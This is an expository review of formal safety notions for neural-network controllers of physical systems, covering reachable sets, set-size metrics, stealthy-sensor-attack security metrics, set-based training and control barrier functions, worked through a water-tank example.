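# Formal safety notions for learned controllers: reachable-set size, control barrier functions, probabilistic safety and tail risk

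## Controlled systems, unsafe states and reachable sets

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Thermostats contain controllers, as do the autopilots that hold aircraft at a set altitude. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, as formulas short enough to study on paper. Increasingly, they instead fit the rules to data or train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the rule to favour commands that earn a higher score. The result is a learned controller, or policy, which in most current work is a neural network.

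Cars and drones can hurt people, so anyone who gives a learned controller charge of one would like proof that it will avoid unsafe states, such as a collision. Control theorists have several precise notions of what such a proof should establish. The most literal is to compute every state the system could reach and check that none is unsafe. Others use regions that the system never leaves, the probability of a failure, or the damage that failures cause. A controller can satisfy one of these notions without satisfying another.

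### The closed loop

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that suffices to predict how the system will behave, such as a car's position, heading and speed. *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for safe control by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), also counts the surroundings as part of the state, including other cars on the road. The control input u is whatever the controller can set at each moment, such as the torque of a motor, within the limits of the hardware. The disturbance w is every other influence on the state. Wind is the usual example, but Hsu and colleagues also include motor wear and errors in the engineer's model of the system.

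In discrete time the system moves in steps, which k counts:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)

Here f is the model, which gives the next state from the present state, the command and the disturbance. In continuous time it gives a rate of change instead, dx/dt = f(x, u, w). Physical models are usually continuous, but digital controllers fit the discrete form because they compute a command, hold it briefly and then compute the next. The difference matters for safety. A car at 30 metres per second whose controller updates ten times a second covers three metres between updates, so a discrete model can place it in front of a post at one step and behind the post at the next, with no collision at either step. A safety proof in discrete time therefore also needs an argument about what happens between steps.

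A controller π maps the state to a command, u_k = π(x_k). Most of the theory assumes that π receives the exact state. Substituting it into the model gives the closed loop, the system together with the controller that steers it:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k)

Only w remains free. One can treat it either as adversarial, taking any value in a bounded set W at every step, or as random, with a known distribution.

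### The running example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show where the safety notions part ways. Let x be the water level in a tank, measured from a mark on the wall. The level starts at the mark, x_0 = 0, and the tank overflows at 1.2, so all states x ≥ 1.2 are unsafe. The disturbance satisfies |w_k| ≤ 0.2 at every step. Two controllers produce two closed loops:

- Controller A: x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + w_k
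- Controller B: x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + 0.5 + w_k

A and B can share the same plant, which is the engineering term for a system without its controller. If the plant is x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k, then A uses the rule u = −0.2x and B uses u = 0.5 − 0.5x. Without disturbances, A holds the tank level at 0, while B raises it to 1 and keeps it there. B also corrects deviations faster, removing half of a deviation in each step, compared with a fifth for A.

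In the random version of the example, each w_k is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation of about 0.115. This Gaussian has the same variance as uniform noise on the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, which is 0.4²/12, or about 0.0133. The two versions of the disturbance are therefore comparable in strength, but the Gaussian has no bound, and about one draw in twelve is larger than 0.2 in absolute value.

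### What makes a learned controller hard to analyse

With A or B, a higher level or a larger disturbance now means a higher level at the next step. The highest and lowest next levels therefore come from the highest and lowest present levels and disturbances, which makes them easy to compute by hand.

This shortcut does not work for neural networks. A common type consists of ReLU neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For each pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network is a linear formula, but a network with 100 such neurons has up to 2^100 patterns. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes the resulting function as non-monotonic, non-convex and highly non-linear. The worst next state can therefore come from the middle of a set of present states, so checking only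 the boundary can miss it. The plant then feeds the result back into the network, which compounds the difficulty at each step.

For a single pass through a ReLU network, deciding whether some input from a given set leads to an output in another given set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. For the closed loop, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can always decide whether the loop ever enters a target set. They built a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple computer with a program and two whole-number counters. The plant simply returns the network's output as the next state. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a loop reaches the program's last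 line would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The theorem concerns unlimited time, and the network in its proof is not a practical flight controller. For a plant this simple and a fixed number of steps, the search is finite, though often too long to complete. The result therefore does not rule out verifying particular controllers, but it explains why researchers settle for approximations and finite horizons.

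### Reachable sets and the safety test

Write F for the unsafe set, the states that the system must never enter. Its complement is the constraint set. Let X_0 be the set of states in which the system may start. The forward reachable set R_k contains every state in which the closed loop can be after k steps, from any start in X_0 and under any allowed disturbances. It grows out of the previous one:

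R_0 = X_0, and R_{k+1} = { f(x, π(x), w) : x in R_k, w in W }

In the tank, R_0 is the point 0. After one step, R_1 is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 under controller A and from 0.3 to 0.7 under controller B.

The reachable tube up to step N is the union of R_0 through R_N. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, define the continuous-time tube similarly, as the union of the reachable sets at all times in an interval. The basic safety test checks whether the forward tube and the unsafe set have any state in common. If they have none, no allowed disturbance can cause a failure before the horizon N. Guarantees for all time usually require an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once inside. The test depends on where the tube lies, though some researchers also use the size of the reachable set as a safety score.

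The same test works backward from F. The backward reachable tube of F contains every state from which some sequence of disturbances brings the closed loop into F within N steps. The controller is safe over the horizon exactly when this tube contains no starting state. Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proved that the forward and backward tests are equivalent for any system in which the start and the inputs determine a unique trajectory. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, separate the states that may reach a set, under at least one disturbance, from those that must reach it, under all of them. A safety check uses the states that may reach the unsafe set, while a check that the system reaches a goal uses the states that must reach it.

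Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, use forward and backward tubes together to verify controllers trained by reinforcement learning with a neural-network model of the system. Because the model is never exact, they estimate its error on data held back from training and let an adversary add any error within the estimated bound. If the forward tube avoids the unsafe set, the controller passes. If it does not, they compute the backward tube and remove it from the set of starting states. The controller is safe from the remaining states. These conclusions depend on the error bound, which is a statistical estimate and may be wrong.

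Backward computation requires finding the inputs that could have produced a given network output, which is harder than running the network. In a 50-step test with a simplified car, Akinwande and colleagues computed 47 steps forward from the start and only three backward from the other end. Mitchell showed that backward methods are also more prone to numerical problems in systems that pull neighbouring trajectories together. Controller B shows why, since it halves a small error in the state at each step when run forwards and doubles it when run backwards.

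### Over-approximation

For most systems, R_k cannot be computed exactly, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a simpler set such as a box that is guaranteed to contain R_k. If the over-approximated tube avoids F, the true tube does too, and the system is safe. The system may still be safe if the over-approximated tube meets F, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system can never reach.

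The excess can build up from step to step, an effect that *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (2025) and many other works call wrapping. Suppose a system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. The tool then rotates that box and encloses it in another upright box. After ten steps, the box's sides are 32 times as long as those of the true set, which has not grown.

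Simulation errs in the opposite direction, because a batch of runs visits only some of the reachable states. One run that enters F disproves safety, but no number of runs that avoid F can prove it. Industry still relies mostly on simulation and testing, as Althoff and colleagues note. One reason is that set-based methods are hard to scale. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, found that researchers had demonstrated these methods mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and that many tools handle only feedforward networks of modest depth. The benchmarks of Akinwande and colleagues include a car with four state variables and an aircraft with six.

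### One controller, or any controller

Everything above assumes a fixed controller. Whether any controller could keep the system safe is a different problem. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The drone's state is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet. The maximal safe set contains only the states from which some controller can keep the system safe for all time, and it is usually smaller than the constraint set.

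Such a controller is easy to find for the tank if the input has no limits. The rule u = −x cancels the present level and leaves x_{k+1} = w_k, which never exceeds 0.2. So if A or B turned out to be unsafe, the cause would be the controller, not the plant.

The term "backward reachable set" has two meanings that are often confused, depending on whether the controller is fixed. With a fixed controller, the set contains the states from which some disturbance leads to failure. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, Wetzlinger and Althoff (2023) leave the control input free, and their minimal backward reachable set contains the states from which the system cannot avoid the unsafe set, whatever the input. They can compute approximations of this set for linear systems with well over a hundred state variables.

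Forward reachability cannot replace backward reachability here, because only the backward tube shows in every case whether a safe input exists. In an example of Mitchell's, a point moves to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at any speed up to 1. It starts somewhere in a rectangle whose right edge is three units from an obstacle. If the obstacle extends two units above and below the centre line, even a point that starts at the middle of that edge can steer past it. If the obstacle extends four units each way, that point hits it whatever the input. The forward tube, taken over all inputs, runs into the obstacle in both cases, since the point could always fly straight on. Mitchell proved that a smaller forward tube, containing only the states that the system reaches from somewhere in the starting set whatever the input, also carries no information about whether a safe input exists,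 because the starting state that leads to the obstacle may differ for each input.

### Can it happen, how likely is it, how bad is it

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. They expressed risk as a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a level of damage. They objected to the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product.

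For a controlled system, the scenario of interest is the state entering F, and the reachability test shows whether this can happen at all under disturbances within W. Kaplan and Garrick added a category to their list for scenarios nobody had thought of, but a reachable set has no equivalent, and the calculation does not cover a gust stronger than W allows.

We need a distribution for w to define the probability of failure over a stated horizon. In the random version of the tank, Gaussian noise can carry the level anywhere in a single step, so failure is possible under every controller and no other measure of safety is of much use. Whether a small probability of failure is acceptable depends on the machine. Hsu and colleagues would tolerate sufficiently rare failures in a robot vacuum cleaner, but note that rare events may be the ones that matter most in a self-driving car.

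A state is either in F or not, so F does not measure how severe a failure is. A water level of 1.21 spills a little and a level of 3 floods the building, but both count as the same failure. To distinguish them, an analyst has to assign a severity to each state, then decide whether to average it over all runs or only over the worst ones.

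## The size of the reachable set as a safety measure

The basic safety test compares the reachable tube with the unsafe set F, so someone must first specify which states are unsafe, which is not always possible. A drone may meet unmapped obstacles, and a designer may have to choose a controller before anyone has decided where the machine will work. Several researchers have therefore scored controllers by the size of the reachable set, which does not depend on F. They reason that disturbances can do less harm if they can only drive the system to a smaller range of states.

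### How to measure a set

For a system with one state variable, the size of the reachable set is the length of an interval. With more variables, size can mean volume or diameter. Volume generalises the product of a box's widths to other shapes. Some neural network researchers use "diameter" to mean the list of widths along the coordinate axes. A set with a smaller volume can still be wider along some axis. For example, an ellipse with semi-axes of 10 and 0.01 has an area of 0.31, a tenth of the area of a circle with radius 1, but extends ten times as far from its centre.

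Many methods for linear systems enclose the reachable set in an ellipsoid, which a single matrix describes:

{ x : xᵀPx ≤ α }

P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and larger eigenvalues mean shorter axes. For a fixed α the volume is proportional to 1/√det P, so its logarithm is −½ log det P plus a constant. Programs minimise −log det P because it is convex, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

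### One step with an ellipsoid

Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018), in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, compute such ellipsoids for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Suppose there is one disturbance, and wᵀWw ≤ 1 for a known matrix W. They look for a matrix P such that the function V(x) = xᵀPx satisfies

V(x_{k+1}) ≤ a V(x_k) + (1 − a) w_kᵀWw_k

for every state and every disturbance, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If V(x_k) is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most a + (1 − a) = 1. No allowed disturbance can then carry the state out of the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1.

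For a fixed a, this requirement is a linear matrix inequality, which standard optimisation software handles well. The program minimises −log det P over the matrices P that satisfy it, repeats this for other values of a, and keeps the smallest ellipsoid. With N separate disturbances, the same argument gives the larger ellipsoid V(x) ≤ (N − a)/(1 − a).

Controller A of the water tank, x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + w_k with |w_k| ≤ 0.2, is simple enough to do by hand. Here W is 1/0.2² = 25. With a = 0.8 the best choice is P = 1, and the requirement holds because

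0.8x² + 5w² − (0.8x + w)² = (0.4x − 2w)² ≥ 0

A level between −1 and 1 therefore stays in that range, and the true reachable sets approach exactly this interval. A poor choice of a makes the interval too wide. With a = 0.7, the best P is 0.64 and the interval extends to 1.25. This is above the overflow mark of 1.2, so the test would reject a safe controller.

### One step with a zonotope

Ellipsoids are awkward to propagate through neural networks because the networks are not linear. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) uses zonotopes instead. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point you can reach from c by adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Its width along an axis is twice the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries on that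 axis.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Applying the layer to the centre and multiplying each generator by the matrix gives the exact output set. For example, an input set from Wendl and colleagues is centred on the origin and has generators (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). A layer that rotates this set by 45 degrees changes the generators to (0.7, 0.7), (0, 0.7) and (0.7, 0), so each output coordinate ranges from −1.4 to 1.4.

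Suppose a layer of ReLU neurons comes next. Because the ReLU function bends at zero, its exact output would no longer be a zonotope, so the tool substitutes a straight line and a margin of error. Between −1.4 and 1.4, the ReLU output is never below the line 0.5x and never more than 0.7 above it. The tool therefore halves the generators, moves the centre to (0.35, 0.35) and adds the generators (0.35, 0) and (0, 0.35) to cover the error. Each coordinate of the result ranges from −0.7 to 1.4. A ReLU neuron never produces a negative output, so the network cannot produce the values in the lowest third of this range. The excess passes into the next layer, then into the plant and into the following time step.

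### A smaller set that is less safe

The tank is simple enough for the reachable sets of both controllers to be exact, so looseness plays no part in comparing them.

| Step | Controller A | Width | Controller B | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.36 to 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.45 to 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.49 to 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.525 to 1.225 | 0.70 |
| Limit | −1.0 to 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.80 |

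B can make the tank overflow at step 3 if the disturbance is close to its maximum three times in a row, while A can never make it overflow. Yet B is the safer controller when judged by size, because its set is never larger than A's and in the limit is less than half as wide.

The width of B's set depends only on how strongly B corrects deviations, not on its target level. If the target were 0 instead of 1, B's limiting set would run from −0.4 to 0.4, which is just as wide but well below the overflow mark. Because size is the same for both versions of B, it cannot measure the risk of overflow. Size is a sound basis for comparison when one reachable set lies inside the other, because the inner set then avoids every unsafe set that the outer one avoids, but neither tank controller's set lies inside the other's.

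### Volume and distance in control-system security

Murguia and colleagues met the same problem in studying the security of industrial control systems, where an attacker may tamper with sensor readings on their way to the controller. An alarm goes off when the readings differ from their predicted values by more than a threshold, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden must keep the difference below it. The difference is then another bounded disturbance, like the noise in the plant and the sensors, and the ellipsoid method applies. The resulting ellipsoid contains all states that hidden tampering can cause, and its volume is one of their two security metrics.

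The other is the minimum distance from this ellipsoid to a set of critical states, such as those in which a vessel exceeds its pressure rating. If the critical states satisfy cᵀx ≥ b, where c has length 1 and b is positive, the distance from an ellipsoid centred on the origin is b − √(α cᵀP⁻¹c). The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends towards the critical states. For controller A this extent is 1, and the distance to the overflow mark is 0.2.

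They tested both metrics on a simulated system with three state variables and three sensors. Tampering with sensor 1 alone gave a volume of 151 and a distance of 8.07, while tampering with sensor 3 alone gave 219 and 8.60, so the larger of these two sets was also further from the critical states. Sensor 2 was worst on both metrics, with a volume of 454 and a distance of 4.20.

The disagreement affects which sensors an operator should pay to protect. If the operator can protect two, Murguia and colleagues recommend sensors 2 and 3, because leaving only sensor 1 exposed keeps the volume as small as possible. Under the distance metric, the operator should protect sensors 1 and 2 instead. If the operator can protect only one, sensor 2 is the best choice under both metrics.

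With all three sensors exposed, the ellipsoid's volume was 4,300 and its distance to the critical states was −23, meaning that they overlapped. This overlap does not prove that hidden tampering can reach those states, because the ellipsoid is only an over-approximation of the reachable set. Murguia and colleagues explain this elsewhere in their paper, but when discussing the example they treat negative distances as proof.

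They also redesign the controller and the alarm to minimize the volume while keeping a required level of performance when nobody is tampering. The performance requirement is essential because, in a plant that is stable by itself, a controller that didn't use its sensor readings would be immune to tampering but useless.

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of such metrics. It separates metrics of an attack's impact (the physical damage) from metrics of the resources it requires, such as the number of sensors someone must compromise. Needing fewer resources suggests that an attack is more likely. A third group, risk metrics, uses probabilities to describe attackers who know the system imperfectly. Volume and distance are impact metrics and don't measure how likely an attack is.

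### The share that overlaps, and the time to get there

Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks*, turned the ellipsoid method into a monitor for a running plant. Before the plant starts, they compute one ellipsoid that bounds the error hidden tampering could introduce into the controller's state estimate, with the noise cut off at a chosen level. While the plant runs, the monitor predicts the estimate over the next several hundred steps, centres a copy of the ellipsoid on each prediction and checks whether any copy overlaps the unsafe set.

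Every copy has the same volume, so an operator could not use the volume as a warning. Azzam and colleagues use two other numbers. The first is the share of the ellipsoid's volume that overlaps the unsafe set. (Their printed formula omits a square root and gives the square of this share.) They argue that the overlap estimates potential impact more precisely than the whole set does. The second is the time until the first overlap, which is roughly how long the operator has to react.

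In the tank example, the share is always zero for controller A. For controller B, it is 4% at step 3, when the first overlap occurs, and then approaches 25%. The share and the time to first overlap both rank the controllers correctly. The share is still not a probability, since most of B's overlap requires a long run of disturbances near the maximum.

Azzam and colleagues tested the monitor on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, which they approximated by a linear model with 50 state variables. When predicting 500 steps ahead, or about 15 minutes, the monitor had a true positive rate of 90.8% and a false positive rate of 4.05%. A false positive was a warning about tampering that the ordinary alarm then caught before it did any damage. Predicting further ahead gave earlier warnings, but more of them were false because the predictions were less accurate.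 In one simulation, tampering made a reactor overflow even though an older metric, based on the distance from the estimated state to the unsafe states, had indicated that the plant was moving slightly away from danger.

### Training controllers to have small sets

Some published methods also train neural-network controllers with a penalty on set size in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. These methods shrink different sets, and the choice of set matters.

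The method of Wendl and colleagues starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring. In ordinary training the actor sees one state at a time. In set-based training it receives a box of all observations within a distance ε of the true state in each coordinate, which covers every sensor error up to that size. Zonotope steps like the one above turn this box into a set of possible actions, and then into a set of possible critic outputs. If c is the centre of the critic's output set, d its width and y the target value, the critic's loss is

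½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln d

The first term makes the critic accurate, the second makes its output set narrow, and the constant η sets the balance between them. Because of the logarithm, halving the width lowers the loss by the same amount whether the set is wide or narrow. The actor is trained to raise the critic's estimate, as usual, but with an added penalty on the logarithms of the widths of the action set. The sum of these logarithms is the log-volume of the smallest box around the action set, so the penalty plays the same role for boxes as the log-determinant does for ellipsoids. A variant that takes less computation penalizes only the action set and trains the critic in the ordinary way.

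Wendl and colleagues compared their set-based training with standard training and with adversarial training, which exposes the actor to individual harmful perturbations. They used four control tasks, including an inverted pendulum and two simplified quadrotors. For each controller, they computed a guaranteed lower bound on the reward under the worst perturbations. They could verify set-based controllers under perturbations of the observed state up to 9 times larger than with standard training. Adversarially trained controllers performed well under the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed bounds were no better than those from standard training.

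Set-based controllers were also faster to verify. On a navigation task, one tool took 2 seconds to verify the set-based controller and 423 seconds for the standard one. Four tools verified the set-based controller, although one took more than half an hour, and only two verified the standard one. However, set-based training was slower, by a factor of about two for the variant that uses less compute, and the controllers behaved more cautiously. One quadrotor controller reached its goal later because it flew more slowly.

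No penalty in this method applies to the set of states. On the simpler quadrotor, the set of reachable altitudes and speeds became much smaller, but the loss does not guarantee this. In the tank, a smaller action set goes with a larger state set. The table below lists four control rules, with the width of each rule's action set when the level reading may be wrong by up to 0.1 and the limiting width of its state set when the reading is exact.

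| Rule | Width of action set | Limiting width of state set |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0 | no limit |
| A: u = −0.2x | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| B: u = 0.5 − 0.5x | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| u = −x | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The ranking is reversed. A rule that never acts has the smallest possible action set, but it lets the level drift to the overflow mark in six steps. Adding reading errors of 0.1 to the calculation widens each finite state set by 0.2 and leaves the order unchanged. In set-based training, the reward term must keep the penalty from pushing the controller towards inaction. The same caution applies to action sets whose radius comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one.

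In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) shrink only the dangerous part of the reachable set. Their rectangular robot must move between two rooms without touching the walls. They divide its possible positions and orientations into thousands of cells, enclose the states it could reach from each cell in one step, and penalise any part of that enclosure outside the safe cells. They do not expect the penalty to reach zero, but whatever remains outside the safe cells shows where violations may still occur and limits their extent.

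They trained three networks. After 50 rounds of retraining, the volume outside the safe cells had fallen by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9%, but all three networks fitted the example trajectories slightly worse. This penalty depends on where the reachable set lies, so it would differ between the two tank controllers. But the bound covers only a single step and does not limit how much further the robot could go after leaving the safe cells.

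*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) trains a controller without a reward. At every training step, a fast tool computes boxes around the states that the system can reach at each time up to a horizon. These boxes are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so training can adjust the weights to reduce a loss that combines the boxes' total volume, their distance from the goal and their overlap with the obstacles.

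In one of their experiments, they trained two controllers for a simple wheeled vehicle, one with a weight of 4 on the volume term and the other with a weight of 0.05. The computed boxes were much tighter with the heavier weight, but sampled trajectories indicated that the true reachable sets were nearly identical. The heavier penalty had made the controller easier to analyse without making the vehicle less sensitive to its starting position, so smaller boxes alone do not show that a controller is steadier. Tighter boxes are still useful because they let a quick tool check the controller during operation. In another of their tests, sampled paths of a simpler controller avoided the obstacles, but its computed boxes overlapped one, so the quick tool could not have proved it safe.

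### Looseness, units and unbounded noise

Except in very simple systems, then, the reported size is that of an enclosure of the reachable set, so it depends on both the controller and the tool. In the earlier example of the rotating square, wrapping made the box's area about 1,000 times too large after ten steps. Comparing two controllers by size is only meaningful with the same tool at the same settings, and even then one may have a smaller reported size because it suits the tool better.

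Size also depends on units. If a state combines a position in metres with an angle in radians, the sum of the set's widths mixes the two units. For example, if one controller's set is 2 metres by 0.2 radians and another's is 1 metre by 0.8 radians, the sums are 2.2 for the first and 1.8 for the second, so the second set counts as smaller. With angles in degrees, the sums are about 13 for the first and 47 for the second, so the order reverses. Volume does not have this defect, because a change of units multiplies all volumes by the same factor. Vlantis and colleagues introduced scaling factors to weight metres and radians differently, but in a product of widths such factors only rescale the whole penalty.

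Volumes from systems with different numbers of state variables are not comparable, so Azzam and colleagues report a ratio. Small differences in width also become large differences in volume when a system has many state variables. In a model with 50 state variables, making every width 10% smaller divides the volume by almost 200.

If the disturbance is Gaussian, the reachable set is infinite for every controller. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) therefore truncates the noise at a level it stays below with a chosen probability, and computes the reachable set under the truncated noise. The paper notes that this probability is not the probability that the state stays inside the set.

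In the random version of the tank, about 92% of disturbances lie within ±0.2. Cutting the noise off there gives controller A the same limiting set as before, from −1 to 1. Although about 8% of disturbances exceed the cut-off, in the long run the level is outside this set at fewer than one step in a million, because leaving it takes several large disturbances in the same direction. If the cut-off keeps 99% of disturbances instead, the set extends to almost 1.5 and includes the overflow mark. The size of the set and the verdict on A therefore depend on the cut-off that the analyst picks.

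### What size does measure

If the disturbance is bounded and the enclosure is reasonably tight, the size of the reachable set measures how far disturbances can push the system from where it would otherwise go. A designer can use this before knowing anything about F. If gusts can push a drone at most half a metre from its planned path, any path that stays more than half a metre from every obstacle is safe, and the same margin works for obstacles added to the map later.

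B looks better in this light because its limiting set extends only 0.4 to either side of its target, against 1.0 for A. An engineer who can choose the target can set B's as high as 0.8 without risking an overflow, but A's only as high as 0.2. B's fault in the example is its target of 1, and once an engineer lowers it, the small size of B's set is an advantage. For choosing a target, a set's width in each direction is more useful than its volume, since a long, thin set has a small volume but still needs a lot of clearance at its ends.

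## Invariant sets and control barrier functions

A reachable tube that avoids the unsafe set F proves safety only up to the horizon N. An invariant set that contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones proves safety for all time. For controller A of the water tank, the levels from −1 to 1 form such a set. In continuous time, a trajectory can leave a set only through its boundary, so we can prove invariance by checking the direction of motion there, without following any trajectory.

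### Nagumo's condition

Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank, h(x) = 1.2 − x describes the levels up to the overflow mark. The gradient ∇h lists the rates of change of h along each state variable. If the closed loop moves according to dx/dt = f(x), leaving out disturbances for now, then h changes at the rate

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x)

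Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that the set is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 at every point of the boundary, which means that the motion there points inward or along the boundary. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives an English version of his German paper.

This form of the result requires a nonzero gradient everywhere on the boundary. The function (1.2 − x)³ defines the same safe water levels as 1.2 − x, but its gradient is zero at the overflow mark, so the test would pass even if the level were rising steadily through it.

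Each state must also have only one possible future. Suppose dx/dt is 2√x for positive x and 0 otherwise, and take the set x ≤ 0. The rate of change is zero at the boundary, so the condition holds, and a system that starts at 0 can stay there. But x = t² also starts at 0 and solves the same equation, and it leaves the set immediately. Nagumo's first theorem therefore guarantees only that some trajectory stays in the set. A later theorem in the same paper guarantees that every trajectory does, provided there is a limit on how much f differs between nearby states. Control theorists now usually assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the change in f is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. ReLU networks have this property, but controllers that switch abruptly between two commands do not.

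Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* that the theorem has no general counterpart in discrete time. A state well inside the set can leave it in a single step, so a proof has to cover the interior as well as the boundary.

### Barrier certificates

In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie turned this idea into a tool for verifying hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and never increases along a trajectory. A trajectory from a starting state can therefore never reach an unsafe state. According to the survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), this amounted to an independent rediscovery of Nagumo's theorem.

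The function B(x) = max(x, 1) − 1.1 works as a certificate for controller A. It equals −0.1 at the start and at least 0.1 in every overflow state. From any level up to 1, the next level under A is at most 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so B stays at −0.1. From a level above 1, the next level is at most 0.8x + 0.2, which is below x, so B falls. The simpler function B(x) = x − 1.2 fails because the level can rise from 0 to 0.2 in the first step, and B rises with it. The certificate has to be flat over the whole range in which the level can rise or fall, and such a function can be hard to find for a system with many state variables.

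### The control barrier function

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, argued that a function that may never move towards its unsafe value is too restrictive away from the boundary. A system far from danger could then never come any closer to it. They allow h to fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

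Here α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, usually α(h) = γh for a constant γ > 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, the inequality is the same as Nagumo's.

To bring in the controller, they use models of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, in which f now stands for the motion without any input and g for the effect of the input. Many models of vehicles and robots have this form. The function h is a control barrier function, or CBF, if in every state some input from the allowed set U satisfies the inequality:

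max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Any Lipschitz continuous controller that always picks such an input keeps h non-negative. For α(h) = γh the proof takes one line:

d/dt (e^{γt} h) = e^{γt} (ḣ + γh) ≥ 0

So e^{γt}h never falls below its initial value, and h(t) ≥ e^{−γt}h(0). If h starts positive, it may shrink towards zero but never reaches it. For other choices of α, suppose h became negative. After the last time h was zero, α(h) would have been negative and ḣ therefore positive, so h would have risen from zero and could not be negative. This second argument needs the inequality to hold just outside the set as well.

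The function α sets how early the system brakes. In *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulate an object that should stay at least 3 metres along a track. Its ordinary controller sets its velocity directly and moves it towards 0 at x/2 metres per second, where x is its position in metres. With h = x − 3 and α(h) = γh, the object may approach the 3-metre line at a speed of no more than γ times its distance from the line. If γ is 3 per second, an object that starts at 10 metres can follow its ordinary controller until 3.6 metres, where the limit begins to bind. If γ is 1 per second, the limit binds from 6 metres. A smaller γ therefore makes the object slow down earlier and more gently, while a larger γ is less restrictive but more short-sighted, as Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) put it in *When are safety filters safe?*

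Moon and colleagues also start the object outside the safe set, at 2 metres. There h is negative, so the inequality requires h to increase, and the object moves back towards 3 metres. Early CBFs lacked this feature because they used functions such as 1/h, which grow to infinity at the boundary and provide no usable constraint beyond it.

The CBF inequality does not exclude any closed and bounded set that Nagumo's condition would accept. The survey by Ames and colleagues shows that if any controller keeps such a set invariant, h satisfies the inequality on it for some α.

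### Disturbances and discrete time

With a bounded disturbance, the inequality must hold for the worst one. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, call h a robust CBF if the best input satisfies the inequality against every allowed disturbance. In discrete time the corresponding condition is

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

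so that after k steps h is at least (1 − γ)^k times its initial value. With γ = 1 the condition only requires that the next state is not outside the set.

Controller A meets this condition for h = 1.2 − x and γ = 0.2. The worst disturbance is 0.2, which gives

h(x_{k+1}) ≥ 1.2 − 0.8x_k − 0.2 = 0.8h(x_k) + 0.04

The right-hand side exceeds the required 0.8h(x_k) by 0.04, so the tank never overflows. In the long run, a value that follows h_{k+1} = 0.8h_k + 0.04 settles at 0.2, which is the margin between A's highest possible level and the mark.

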